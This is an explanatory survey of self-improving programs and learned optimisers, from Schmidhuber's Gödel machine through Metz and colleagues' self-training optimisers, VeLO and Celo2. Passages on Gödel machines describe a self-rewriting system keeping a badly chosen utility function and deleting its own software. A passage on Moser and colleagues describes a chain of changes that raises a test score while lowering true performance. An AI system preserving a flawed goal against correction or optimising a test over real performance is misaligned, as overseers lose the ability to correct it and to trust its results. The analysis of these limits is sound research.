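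Gödel machines are named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own provability. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts that share the computer's time. The problem solver acts in the environment and may be any existing method. The proof searcher looks for better versions of the whole program, including better versions of itself.

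The proof searcher works from axioms that describe:

- how each instruction changes the state of the computer
- which inputs count as reward, and what actions and computation cost
- what is known about the environment, for instance a set of probability distributions that might govern it
- the standard rules of arithmetic, probability and logic
- the program's own initial code
- the utility function, which is usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life

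A program that contains a full description of itself sounds circular, but Schmidhuber points out that programs can print their own code.

The searcher runs short programs that construct proofs. They can add an axiom to the current proof, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record the present contents of part of the machine's memory as a fact. Since these are the only ways to extend a proof, no invalid step can enter it. Such a program can also propose new code, called *switchprog*. The search succeeds when the last line of a proof has this form:

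utility if the machine switches at time t > utility if it does not switch at time t

The time t is slightly in the future because finishing and checking the proof take time. If t has not yet passed, the machine waits until t and then transfers control to switchprog, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher and the axioms.

### Why a proved rewrite is optimal

Hill climbing can take a small gain now and miss a larger one. Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* rules this out, in a limited sense, for a machine that accepts the first improvement it can prove. If the machine does not switch, it keeps searching and may find better code later. The right-hand side of the inequality, which is the value of not switching, therefore already includes the value of every rewrite the searcher would go on to find, so a proof that switching is better also shows that it is better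 than waiting.

Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left to run and earns 1 unit of reward per step. Its axioms imply that, after another 100 steps, the present searcher will find a rewrite that raises the reward to 3 units per step. The machine now evaluates a different rewrite that would immediately raise it to 2 units per step.

| Option | Total reward |
| --- | --- |
| Keep the present code and wait | 100 × 1 + 900 × 3 = 2,800 |
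| Switch to code that earns 2 but has no proof searcher | 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 |
| Switch to code that earns 2 and keeps the searcher | 100 × 2 + 900 × 3 = 2,900 |

The machine can prove that the last option is better than waiting, so it can switch to it. It cannot prove this of the code without a searcher, even though that code doubles its present income. A useful proof therefore covers how a rewrite affects all later rewrites, which is why Schmidhuber says the machine collapses all the meta-levels into one.

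The guarantee depends on the axioms, utility function and searcher that the machine started with. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. They must also be true of the real computer and environment, or a valid proof may lead to a harmful rewrite. The rewrite is optimal only compared with carrying on as before, which leaves out even a far better program if the searcher would not find it in time.

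### Why there is no speed guarantee in practice

The machine has to find a proof before it can benefit from the theorem. Schmidhuber's initial searcher looks for one in phases. In phase i, it runs every proof-constructing program whose assigned probability P is at least 2⁻ⁱ, and gives each one 2ⁱ × P steps. A program with probability 1/8 first runs in phase 3, for one step, and gets two steps in phase 4. More probable programs get more time, and no program can hold up the search by running forever.

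Schmidhuber proves that this search has the best possible order of complexity. If some program can find proofs of difficulty k in f(k) steps, the search takes at most a constant multiple of f(k) steps. The constant is about 1/P, where P is the probability of that program, and it does not grow as the proofs get harder. Computer scientists often ignore such constants when comparing how methods scale.

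The constant is the main problem here. If the language has K instructions, a program of length L has probability 1/Kᴸ. With 10 instructions and a program 20 instructions long, the constant is 10²⁰. A computer running a billion steps per second would take about 3,200 years to run that many. The proof might need a much longer program, and a useful rewrite might have no proof at all.

In principle, the machine can remove this slowdown by rewriting its proof searcher. Schmidhuber considers this its main advantage over earlier methods by Levin and by Marcus Hutter, whose fixed search procedures always carry constant factors that he puts at far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. But the slow initial searcher has to find the first improvement. He ends the paper by asking which useful theorems people should add as axioms so that the machine would not have to prove them from scratch.

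### The cost of proofs

Schmidhuber gives several answers to the objection that proving theorems is hard. He says that computers already help with important proofs, and that people also struggle when a proof is hard to find. The machine also only has to prove which of two utilities is higher, without calculating either exactly. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the brief time it takes to install the new version.

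This makes the idea more plausible for simple rewrites but does not make it practical for complex ones. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink, a member of Schmidhuber's group, said that work on an implementation was still under way. He had built a system that could interrupt and inspect its own running code about 50 million times a second, and he regarded that part of the problem as solved. He did not yet know how well automated provers would handle proofs about running code that included the prover itself.

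Better provers would reduce the computation needed for the search, but the machine would still need correct axioms about its environment. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) say it is difficult to obtain both the model and the proof for a complex learning system. They replace the proof with a statistical test. Their system compares a new version with the current one on fresh data and adopts the new version only if the evidence that it is better is strong enough. Each further test is stricter, which keeps the probability of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

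One of their experiments shows why such a limit is needed. It ran 2,000 sequences of 40 proposed changes to a numerical method. When a quick test on eight samples decided what to adopt, 76.5% of the sequences adopted at least one change that was not an improvement.

Statistical evidence can also be hard to gather. Wu and colleagues give a bound for one simple test, under which about 240,000 paired comparisons are enough for a 90% chance of adopting a one-point improvement in accuracy at the first attempt, with a total error limit of 5%. Other tests may need fewer. Their guarantee covers only the chosen measure of performance and does not extend to global optimality. Their system cannot rewrite the part that runs the tests, whereas a Gödel machine can rewrite its proof searcher. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 also drops the proof. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*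 (2026) describes it as using benchmark tests instead.

### Improvements that no proof can reach

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine may therefore ignore some real improvements because it cannot prove them. Schmidhuber accepts this limit but argues that people could not justify such improvements either. He also responds to results showing that no general method can decide how arbitrary programs behave, pointing out that they concern infinitely many possible inputs, while a machine with a limited life will meet only finitely many.

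Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) make the objection precise in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. For any automatic gate that always reaches a decision on whether to accept a proposed program, they construct a program that runs the gate on its own code, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. No such gate can therefore accept every real improvement and nothing else, even if randomness is added to it.

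A Gödel machine with true axioms accepts only rewrites that are improvements, but it misses some improvements. This is a reasonable trade-off if most useful rewrites have fairly simple proofs, which nobody has established.

Moser and colleagues also show that a gate that tests a limited number of proposals for a limited time can meet both requirements, but only as measured by that test. They construct a chain of changes in which every step raises the test score but lowers true performance. Schmidhuber's appeal to a limited life works only if the proof, unlike a short test, covers everything that matters during that life.

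The machine may also be unable to justify replacing its proof searcher with one that uses the same axioms. People would find it obvious that if the new searcher makes only changes it has proved useful, its changes will be useful. But this assumes that whatever the new searcher proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result related to Gödel's, prevents a consistent system of this kind from proving that everything it can prove is true. Schmidhuber answers worries about later rewrites by saying that the first proof already covers them. That holds once the machine has such a proof, but Löb's theorem casts doubt on whether it can get one. In the MIRI interview, Steunebrink still listed this among the possible theoretical hurdles.

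### The choice of utility

A machine that can rewrite everything might replace its utility function with one that gives huge rewards for nothing. Schmidhuber argues convincingly that the machine would evaluate every rewrite by its present utility function, including a rewrite of that function. It would adopt the new function only if it could prove that doing so served its present goal.

The same mechanism preserves a badly chosen goal. If people write a utility function that omits something they care about, nothing leads the machine to add it, and its proofs will still be valid. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment where the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible. There the machine may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher, because it no longer needs that code, and this rewrite would be optimal in the theorem's sense.

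No part of the Gödel machine's software is permanently fixed, but people still have to supply the axioms and utility function that justify its first change. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes giving language models the same guarantee, with both supplied from outside as data that the system can read but not alter.

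## 2001 to 2020: learned optimisers and the first test on themselves

A Gödel machine could rewrite all of its software, but only after finding a proof, which might take impractically long. Two years before Schmidhuber described it, researchers had begun a more modest line of work. They used gradient descent as a fixed outer rule to train an inner learning procedure. The learned rules worked, but they were not yet self-referential.

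### Learning without changing any weights

Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, wanted to train learning rules too large for evolutionary search. They used recurrent networks, which can store information in the signals they feed back to themselves as well as in their weights, and so can still learn when their weights are frozen. The signals hold what the network has learned so far about the current problem, and the weights determine how each new example changes the signals. The weights therefore encode a learning rule, and gradient descent on the weights improves that rule.

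At each step, the network receives the arguments of an unknown function and predicts the function's value. It also receives the correct value for the previous step, so it can work out its last error, but not the current value, which it could copy. After a set number of examples, the function changes. The outer loss counts every error, including the first few on each function, so the network has to learn each function quickly to do well.

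Of the recurrent designs tested, only the *long short-term memory* network (LSTM) succeeded. Its memory cells can hold a value over many steps. One LSTM with 5,373 weights learned unfamiliar quadratic functions of two variables from about 35 examples each.

A companion paper, *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001), examined what the memory cells contained. A network trained on the 16 logical functions of two inputs had given each function its own four-digit binary code. It "learned" by identifying which of the 16 it was facing, a method that would not work for a large set of functions. The network for quadratic functions produced a signal that shrank roughly as one over the number of examples seen. Younger and colleagues believe it used this signal to give early errors more influence, much as a person might start with a large step size and reduce it.

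The length of the sequences also affected the learned rule. On one class of smooth functions, a network trained with 64 examples per function needed about 10 examples to learn a new one. A network trained with 1,000 examples per function needed about 50, but ended with a slightly smaller error. The choice of sequence length caused much more trouble in later work.

### A network in place of the update rule

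In Hochreiter's system, the same network contains both the model and the learning rule, so nobody can take the rule out and apply it to another model. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, separated the two. Their update rule is

new w = w + g(gradient, memory; θ)

where w is a parameter of the model, g is an LSTM and θ stands for the LSTM's weights. The LSTM has two layers of 20 units. It uses the same weights for every parameter of the model but keeps a separate memory for each one. A small LSTM can therefore train a model with tens of thousands of parameters. The memory lets it take past gradients into account, as hand-written rules do with *momentum*, a running average of earlier gradients.

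For outer training, the LSTM trains a model for 100 steps. The outer loss is the sum of the model's losses at all 100 steps, because the final loss alone would give the LSTM very little to learn from. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, works backwards through 20 steps at a time to find how each LSTM weight affected the outer loss. Adam, a widely used hand-written optimiser, then changes each weight by a step based on running averages of its gradients and their squares.

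Andrychowicz and colleagues compared the LSTM with Adam and three other standard optimisers, whose step sizes they had tuned. The LSTM did better at minimising random quadratic functions and at training a small classifier of handwritten digits. It was still ahead after 200 steps, twice the length of its training runs, and when the classifier had 40 hidden units instead of 20, or two hidden layers instead of one.

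The optimiser failed when they changed the function that the classifier's units compute from a smooth curve to one with a sharp corner. For a larger image classifier, they had to use two LSTMs, one for each kind of layer. Lv, Jiang and Li (2017) report in *Learning Gradient Descent* that the loss rises dramatically when this optimiser runs for much more than 200 steps.

### The bias from short unrolls

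Short unrolls tend to favour steps that are too small. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and the loss a² + 0.01b², which is steep in a and shallow in b. The gradient for a also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 2, like the noise that comes from learning on small samples of data. A large step size keeps a fluctuating, which raises the loss. A small step size lets a settle within a few steps, but b then hardly moves.

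Suppose b starts at about 7, which adds 0.5 to the loss, and a has already settled into the jumping that a step size of 0.1 causes. The table shows the average loss from there.

| Length of run | Step size 0.1 | Step size 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 steps | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 500 steps | 0.18 | 0.42 |

Outer training on 20-step unrolls would choose 0.01, although over 500 steps this more than doubles the loss.

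In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) analysed a noisy quadratic loss of this general kind and then ran experiments on standard datasets. Even with unrolls of 100 steps, outer training chose step sizes that were several orders of magnitude too small.

Cutting a long run into short segments does not remove the bias. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2019), Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues used outer training to adjust Adam's step size, starting close to the best value, while Adam trained a small network for 10,000 steps. With short segments, outer training moved the step size away from the best value and made the result worse, while segments of 1,000 steps or more improved the result. The summed gradients from very short segments tended to point opposite to the true gradient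 over the whole run.

### Exploding gradients and a jagged outer loss

The obvious remedy is to use longer unrolls, but gradients through long unrolls can become useless. Take the loss w² again, with w starting at 1. After T steps with step size α, the loss is (1 − 2α)²ᵀ. Its derivative with respect to the step size is

−4T × (1 − 2α)²ᵀ⁻¹

| Step size | Derivative after 20 steps | Derivative after 100 steps |
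| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −0.013 | −2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 1.1 | 98,000 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

The derivative is extremely large with the large step size but nearly zero with the small one, because w has already reached zero and a slightly different step size would make no difference. Metz and colleagues derive the general formula for this derivative, which multiplies one factor for every step of the run. Each factor depends on the curvature of the loss at that step. If the factors tend to be larger than 1 in some direction, the product can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

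Even a correct gradient may give little indication of which way to go. Metz and colleagues give the example of a loss with two valleys, one at w = 0 and a deeper one near w = 3.5. An optimiser with little momentum settles in the first valley. With slightly more, it rolls through into the second, and with more still, it swings between them before ending in one or the other. As the run gets longer, a graph of the final loss against momentum develops near-vertical cliffs, and the slope on either side of a cliff does not indicate the drop.

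Real networks have the same problem. In one test, Metz and colleagues trained a small network with 100 step sizes between 0.1469 and 0.1484 and kept everything else the same, including the random numbers. The runs began almost identically, but within 40 steps they had produced very different networks. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams had already found in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) that this kind of gradient becomes uninformative at high step sizes.

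### Smoothing the outer loss with an evolution strategy

Outer training can get round the cliffs by minimising a blurred version of the outer loss L(θ), where θ is the optimiser's weights. The blurred loss is the average of L(θ + ε), where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For example, suppose L jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point and is flat everywhere else. The ordinary gradient is zero on both sides of the jump. With σ at 0.1, the blurred loss rises gradually, with a slope of 4 at the jump and 2.4 at a distance of 0.1 from it, so gradient descent can move θ towards the lower side.

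An evolution strategy can estimate the gradient of the blurred loss from scores alone. The usual version draws the noise in opposite pairs, which statisticians call *antithetic sampling*. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, give the formula:

gradient estimate = 1/(Nσ²) × sum over N/2 pairs of ε × [L(θ + ε) − L(θ − ε)]

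Each pair requires two complete unrolls, one with the noise added to the weights and one with it subtracted. If adding the noise gives the lower loss, a step against the estimated gradient moves the weights in that direction. Take the loss θ² at θ = 1, with a noise standard deviation σ of 0.1 and a draw ε of 0.1. The two losses are 1.21 and 0.81. Multiplying their difference, 0.40, by ε and dividing by 2σ² gives 2, the true gradient. A draw of ε = 0.05 would give only 0.5, so a good estimate averages over many pairs.

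The formula doesn't differentiate through the run, so it has no long product of derivatives that could explode. The method stores no intermediate steps, and many computers can evaluate pairs at the same time. However, its estimates are noisy, especially when θ contains thousands of weights. Metz and colleagues compared it with backpropagation through the same blurred loss. At the start of outer training, the variance of the backpropagation estimate was about five orders of magnitude lower than that of the ES estimate. By the end, it was about twenty orders of magnitude higher, while the ES variance had stayed roughly constant. They therefore combined the two estimates, giving more weight to whichever was less noisy at the time.

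This let them lengthen the unrolls from 50 steps to 10,000 over the course of outer training. The resulting optimiser had only about 1,000 weights. On small image classifiers like those it had trained on, it was faster than tuned Adam in running time, even though each of its steps took longer. It also reached a lower test loss when the outer loss measured performance on held-out data. An otherwise identical optimiser whose outer loss used only the training data learned to overfit.

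Even with smoothing, short unrolls bias the estimate, because an evolution strategy measures the loss only within the current segment. Vicol and colleagues address this bias with *persistent evolution strategies*. Each noisy copy of the optimiser continues its own training run from one segment to the next, with fresh noise in each segment. The method multiplies the loss in a segment by the sum of all the noise the copy has received so far, so a change made in the first segment can be credited for a lower loss in the tenth. The estimate is unbiased for the smoothed loss, but it can have higher variance. Vicol, Kolter and Swersky (2023), in *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single*, later reduced the variance by drawing the noise once for each run and keeping it fixed.

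### Stacked hypergradients

The towers of step sizes that Chandra and colleagues built go to the other extreme, with an unroll of a single step. The rule for one level follows from the last update of the model:

current w = previous w − α × previous gradient

If α had been slightly larger, w would have moved further by the previous gradient times the increase, in the negative direction. The current gradient gives the effect of that movement on the loss. Multiplying the two gives

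derivative of the loss with respect to α = −(current gradient × previous gradient)

Gradient descent subtracts β times this derivative, so the two minus signs cancel, giving the step-size rule of Baydin and colleagues. In a model with many parameters, the rule multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds the products.

For Adam, the same derivation produces long formulas for four different settings, and each added level would need new ones. Chandra and colleagues have software do the differentiation instead. Deep-learning software records each calculation so that it can work backwards through it, and normally cuts the record off after every step. Chandra and colleagues move the cut so the record still includes how α affected the last update. The software then computes the derivative for α along with those for the weights. The code that adjusts α is itself an optimiser with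 a step size, so another optimiser can adjust that step size in the same way. Users can stack any number of optimisers, whether of the same type, such as Adam adjusted by Adam, or of different types.

On handwritten digits, taller towers had worked with a wider range of starting step sizes. A 2022 version of the work, which won an Outstanding Paper award at the NeurIPS conference, found the same trend in larger networks. In one test, Chandra and colleagues adapted a 152-layer image classifier to a new dataset. With a fixed step size of 0.000001, its error was 91.5%. Adding one level cut the error to about 11%, whether the step size started at 0.000001 or 0.0001. Adding a second level also allowed significant progress from a starting step size of 0.01. Each level added only 1–2% to the running time.

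On another image classifier, a single added level learned to lower the step size during training. Its schedule closely resembled one that experts had designed by hand, and it reached the same test loss.

However, if the starting values higher up the tower were too large, training diverged in every network bigger than the digit classifier. Chandra and colleagues therefore made each level's starting value smaller than the one below it, and used different values depending on whether the bottom step size was small or large. This weakens the claim that taller towers free people from choosing settings, because the researchers still chose some of the upper settings based on the lower ones.

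A one-step unroll should also suffer from the most extreme form of short-horizon bias. In the two-parameter example, when a jumps back and forth across its minimum, successive gradients point in opposite directions and the rule lowers α, even if b still has far to go. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that Wu and colleagues found this bias in a closely related method, but cite encouraging results on large language tasks. Their own results suggest that the bias need not be ruinous when the starting step size is far too small, because any increase then helps immediately.

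Unlike towers, learned optimisers can in principle find update rules that nobody has written. But by 2019, even the best had been trained on a narrow range of tasks.

### Six thousand tasks

In 2020, Metz and colleagues tried to train an optimiser that would work on new problems without tuning. They assembled about 6,000 training tasks, including image classifiers, language models, networks that compress and reconstruct data, and simple mathematical functions. To limit the computation needed for outer training, they allowed only tasks that took less than a tenth of a second per step.

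The optimiser has two parts. An LSTM works on each *tensor*, a block of parameters such as the weights of one layer. Its inputs include averages and variances of the parameters and gradients in the block, the block's shape, and the model's loss on training data and on held-out data. It exchanges information with the LSTMs for the other blocks and sends 17 numbers to the second part, a very small network that runs once for every parameter. This second network also receives the parameter's value, its gradient and several running averages. It produces two main numbers, p and q, and changes the parameter by an amount proportional to

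exp(p) × q

This form lets the network easily produce changes of very different sizes. The network also sends a summary back to the LSTM. This division saves computation because the larger network runs only once per block.

Outer training used an evolution strategy with antithetic pairs and a noise level of 0.01. It ran on 1,024 multi-core computers in parallel, with unrolls of 240 to 360 steps. When progress stopped, Metz and colleagues picked several promising optimisers by hand and continued training them. They tried gradually lengthening the unrolls to 10,000 steps, and they tried persistent evolution strategies, which gave similar results in half the time. Altogether, training one optimiser took about 5,000 processor-years and 200 megawatt-hours of electricity.

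Optimisers trained on small subsets of the tasks did poorly on new tasks. Training on more tasks made a large difference, improving both the average result and its consistency. The next table compares the finished optimiser with hand-written ones on 100 tasks it had not trained on. Metz and colleagues rescaled the losses to make them comparable across tasks, and lower losses are better.

| Optimiser | Settings tried per task | Mean loss | Median loss |
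| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned optimiser | 1 | 0.113 | 0.029 |
| Adam, same step size for all tasks | 1 | 0.262 | 0.093 |
| Adam, step size tuned for each task | 14 | 0.152 | 0.063 |
| Variant of Adam, settings from a prepared list | 10 | 0.086 | 0.039 |
| Variant of Adam, settings from a prepared list | 100 | 0.047 | 0.031 |

The learned optimiser has the best median result in the table, but its mean is worse than that of a list of ten settings. It probably does well on most tasks and badly on a few, which is a drawback because it has no settings to adjust. On larger image classifiers, it matched tuned Adam on one dataset and did slightly worse on a harder one. It also needed more than five times as much memory per parameter as Adam.

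The learned optimiser had developed at least one behaviour that nobody programmed. On the loss ½(x − y)², every point on the line x = y is equally good, and Adam goes to the nearest one. The learned optimiser moves towards the line but also drifts along it to zero. This may be because the outer loss had measured performance on held-out data, and keeping parameters small often helps a model on new data.

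### The optimiser trains new optimisers

Metz and colleagues had used Adam to update the learned optimiser's weights throughout outer training. In a final experiment, they used the finished optimiser instead, to train new learned optimisers that started with random weights. The new optimisers trained models on the usual tasks, and the evolution strategy estimated from the results how the new optimisers' weights should change. The finished optimiser, whose own weights stayed fixed, converted these estimates into weight updates.

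The researchers used the finished optimiser to train new learned optimisers, and compared it with Adam at two step sizes. One was the step size they had used to train the finished optimiser, and the other was the one that worked best over 10,000 outer steps. Over those steps, the finished optimiser improved the new ones about as quickly as well-tuned Adam did, even though no task in its training set had resembled training an optimiser. The gradients were also unusually noisy, and for technical reasons the finished optimiser had to work without the held-out loss it normally receives.

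After 10,000 outer steps, the new optimisers got worse. Metz and colleagues suggest that the finished optimiser needed longer runs in its own training, which had never gone beyond 10,000 inner steps. This is the same run-length problem, now in outer training. After its first phase, the original training had taken at least another 10,000 outer steps to lengthen the unrolls, so the finished optimiser probably could not have carried out the whole procedure that produced it.

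The learned optimiser also needed a hand-written limit. Metz and colleagues had always restricted each number in the gradient estimate to between −0.1 and 0.1 before passing it to Adam. When they removed this limit, the finished optimiser made no progress, even though it contained a learned limit of its own. Adam had also failed without the hand-written limit, so the weakness was not specific to the learned optimiser, and the success of both depended partly on that limit.

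### The comparison with a compiler

Metz and colleagues compare this result to the first time a compiler can compile itself. The first compiler for a new language needs another tool to translate it, such as a compiler for an older language. Once it can compile its own source code, programmers can use it to build later versions without the older tool. Compiling itself also shows that the compiler can handle a large and complicated program.

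The comparison with a compiler that compiles its own source code works well as a measure of ability, but such a compiler should produce a program that behaves exactly as it does. The finished optimiser had no source code to translate. It started from random weights and produced new optimisers whose weights differed from its own. The experiment covered only one generation, so it does not show whether the new optimisers could have trained others in turn, or whether quality would have fallen with each generation.

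The test no longer used Adam, but any skill its replacement had at changing weights came from training in which Adam made every update. People had also designed both networks, written the evolution strategy, the outer loss and the limit on gradients, and chosen the tasks. A year later, the same group tried to do without Adam entirely by having optimisers that started with random weights train one another.

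## From 2021: randomly initialised optimisers that train one another

In January 2021, Metz and colleagues removed Adam from outer training. They gave ten learned optimisers random weights, had them train one another, and used population-based training to keep the better ones.

Each optimiser was trained to get better at training models on a wide range of tasks, including image classification and language modelling. It could also serve as the outer optimiser for another member of the population, turning gradient estimates into changes to that member's weights.

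### The algorithm

1. Give ten learned optimisers random weights. For each one, pick another member of the population at random as its outer optimiser.
2. Let each optimiser train models. After every unroll, estimate how its weights should change, and let its outer optimiser make the change.
3. About every three hours, pick two optimisers at random and compare them on 100 tasks.
4. Keep the winner's weights, together with the outer optimiser that was training the winner.
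5. With a 50% chance, pick a different outer optimiser from the population at random.
6. With a 10% chance, pick a new unroll length from 200, 300, 400 and 800 steps.
7. Go back to step 2.

Suppose optimiser A, which C is training, beats optimiser B, which D is training. A copy of A then replaces B and keeps C as its outer optimiser, unless the 50% draw replaces C with another optimiser, F. If F trains the copy well, the copy will probably win a later comparison and the pairing will spread, but if F trains it badly, the copy will probably lose and the pairing will disappear.

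No score directly measures how well an optimiser trains other optimisers. Selection favours that skill only indirectly, because an optimiser with a good trainer tends to win. The self-reference is also indirect. Optimiser A can train optimiser B while B trains A, and as copies of the winners spread, more and more optimisers are trained by close relatives.

Ten days of training has room for about 80 three-hour rounds. If the population made one comparison per round, each optimiser would have taken part in about 16 comparisons. The population would have drawn a new outer optimiser about 40 times and a new unroll length about 8 times. That is very little selection for an evolutionary search, so most of the improvement had to come from the weight updates between comparisons.

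The run used at most 120 million core-hours, or about 13,700 core-years, for all ten optimisers on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores. The finished optimiser of 2020 had taken about 5,000 processor-years by itself.

### From divergence to better results than tuned Adam

To track progress during the run, Metz and colleagues had each optimiser train models on 100 tasks for 10,000 steps and averaged the results. They compared these averages with the results of two versions of Adam. For one, they tried 15 step sizes between 0.000001 and 10, using the same step size for every task. For the other, they used the best step size for each task.

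At first, the optimisers diverged or learned slowly, as expected when every trainer has random weights. After several days, they performed as well as Adam did with a single step size for all tasks. Outer training then sped up, and by the end the optimisers outperformed Adam even when its step size was tuned separately for each task. This is a strong result because the learned optimisers had no settings to adjust.

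Unlike in the 2020 comparison, the 100 tasks came from the same collection that the population trained on. The 2021 result therefore shows that the population became good at the kinds of training in that collection, but not how well it would do on other kinds.

### The evidence for positive feedback

Metz and colleagues attribute the acceleration to positive feedback, in which better optimisers make better trainers and so produce better optimisers. Some feedback almost certainly occurred, because the random trainers made little progress while the later ones made a lot, and 80 comparisons could hardly have found good weights for a neural network without useful updates between them.

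It is much harder to say how much of the acceleration came from feedback, because a fixed update rule can also produce a slow start followed by a rapid rise. For example, a score equal to 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) is almost flat when w is very negative. If gradient ascent, which follows the slope upwards, starts at w = −4 with a fixed step size of 10, the score rises from 0.02 to 0.07 in the first five steps and then to 0.77 in the next three. The score rises faster because the search has reached a steeper part of the curve, even though the rule is unchanged. Random optimisers may start in a similarly flat region, where nearly all of them fail and small changes to their weights make little difference.

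A second population could have separated these explanations if it had used the same tasks, selection and computing power, but Adam as the outer optimiser for every member. If it had accelerated just as sharply, the shape of the curve would be weak evidence of self-improvement. The paper has no such run, and its Adam curves show Adam training the models, not the optimisers. Another good test would have been to freeze outer optimisers from different days and use each to train the same new optimiser from random weights. If the later ones trained it faster, the difference would measure how much the outer optimisers had improved.

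The paper is also very short and shows only one population. It does not show how often ten random optimisers would fail to start improving, or whether five would have been enough. Metz and colleagues say that their set of tasks was probably larger than self-training required, but that they lacked the resources to try other sets.

Still, unlike the 2020 test, the experiment showed that a group of learned optimisers could get from random weights to a good update rule without any updates from a hand-written optimiser.

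People still wrote the selection rules and chose the tasks, the score, the gradient estimation method and the network design. The network design probably helped a great deal at the start. An optimiser built like the one from 2020 receives gradients and their running averages as inputs, the same quantities Adam uses. Even with random weights, some of these networks will happen to move roughly downhill, and selection can then favour them as trainers.

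### VeLO and the retest of 2022

Three of the four researchers behind the 2021 population returned to self-training the following year, with a much more capable optimiser. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained a learned optimiser with about 4,000 TPU-months of computation (a TPU is a chip that Google designed for neural networks). They used about a hundred times as much computation as was used for the 2020 optimiser, and about a thousand times as many training tasks.

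VeLO keeps the two-network design of 2020, but the larger network sets the weights of the tiny one instead of sending it extra inputs. Different blocks of parameters can therefore have quite different update rules with little added overhead. Outer training minimised only the loss at the end of a full run, which avoids the bias from short unrolls. As a result, VeLO may let the loss level off or even rise partway through.

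VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned step size on all 83 small test tasks. On about half of them, Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000. But VeLO became unreliable in runs of more than 200,000 steps, and it sometimes did badly on types of model not included in its training.

Its training tasks had included training other learned optimisers, which might have prepared it well for self-training. The next table shows the results when Metz and colleagues used their trained optimisers as outer optimisers.

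| New optimiser | Tasks it had to learn | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small earlier designs, with gradients from an evolution strategy | One task at a time, three tests | Matched or beat Adam as outer optimiser in two tests, diverged in the third |
| Small earlier designs, with gradients from backpropagation | One task at a time, five tests | Matched or beat Adam in all five, but with much less stable training |
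| Small per-parameter network | Four small image tasks | Matched tuned Adam |
| VeLO's own design | Four small image tasks | Diverged; with batches four times larger, more stable but behind tuned Adam |
| VeLO's own design | The full set | VeLO diverged quickly |
| The 2020 design | The full set | VeLO kept improving it |

The tests on the full set used about 4,000 machines and were too expensive to repeat carefully. Their two results are still informative because the training setup was the same and only the design of the new optimiser differed. VeLO could improve an optimiser of an older design but not one of its own design.

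Metz and colleagues suspected that a design like VeLO's, in which one network sets the weights of another, was too unlike the models VeLO had learned to train. Noisy gradient estimates were also part of the problem, since training on the small image tasks had been more stable with larger batches, which reduce the noise. They concluded that self-improving optimisers were "currently out of reach" and that the optimisers from the 2020 and 2021 experiments had not been reliable enough to do all the outer training alone.

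This makes the 2021 result look less general but does not contradict it. VeLO's weights were fixed while it trained the new optimisers, and there was no population from which to replace it when training went wrong. In the 2021 setup, a trainer that made its partner diverge would soon have dropped out of the population. The 2021 optimisers were also based on the 2020 design, which VeLO could train too. So self-training may work when the optimisers are easy to train and selection removes the failures.

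The VeLO tests do count against one assumption in the 2021 paper, that an optimiser able to train models on a sufficiently wide range of tasks could also train itself effectively. VeLO was trained on a far wider range of tasks, including some that involved learned optimisers, and still could not train its own design.

No one seems to have rerun the 2021 population at a larger scale since. Research on learned optimisers has mostly turned to reducing the compute needed for outer training and making the resulting optimisers more useful.

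### Cheaper learned optimisers in 2026

*CELO2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) starts from two problems with VeLO, which took a lot of compute to train and had trouble with large models. Its optimiser, Celo2, took 4.5 hours of outer training on a single graphics processor. That is less than 1/600,000 of the chip-hours used for VeLO, although the chips are different. In the training tasks, very small models classified images from four datasets, reduced to 8 by 8 pixels.

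Celo2 learns much less than VeLO does. A tiny network, with eight units in each of its two hidden layers, proposes a change for each parameter. Hand-written steps then take over:

- For a weight matrix, an *orthogonalisation* step adjusts the proposed changes so that a few strong directions do not drown out the weaker ones.
- A normalisation step scales the changes to a standard size.
- The user chooses the step size and how it should vary during training.
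- For other parameters, such as the offsets added to each unit's input, a version of Adam makes the changes.

The network was more dependable when it controlled less of the update. When Moudgil and colleagues added an exponential factor like the one in the 2020 optimiser to a simpler version of Celo2, the loss on a small language model rose from 3.812 to 3.900. Removing the normalisation raised the loss to 3.961.

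Multiplying each training model's starting parameters by a random factor helped even more. This forces the optimiser to handle gradients of very different sizes. Without it, the loss was 4.417.

The finished optimiser trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than anything in its own training, and did better than VeLO and AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam. It also trained an image model for 50,000 steps, 25 times longer than its longest training run. But Celo2 stores more numbers per parameter than Adam and takes about 1.3 times as long to run.

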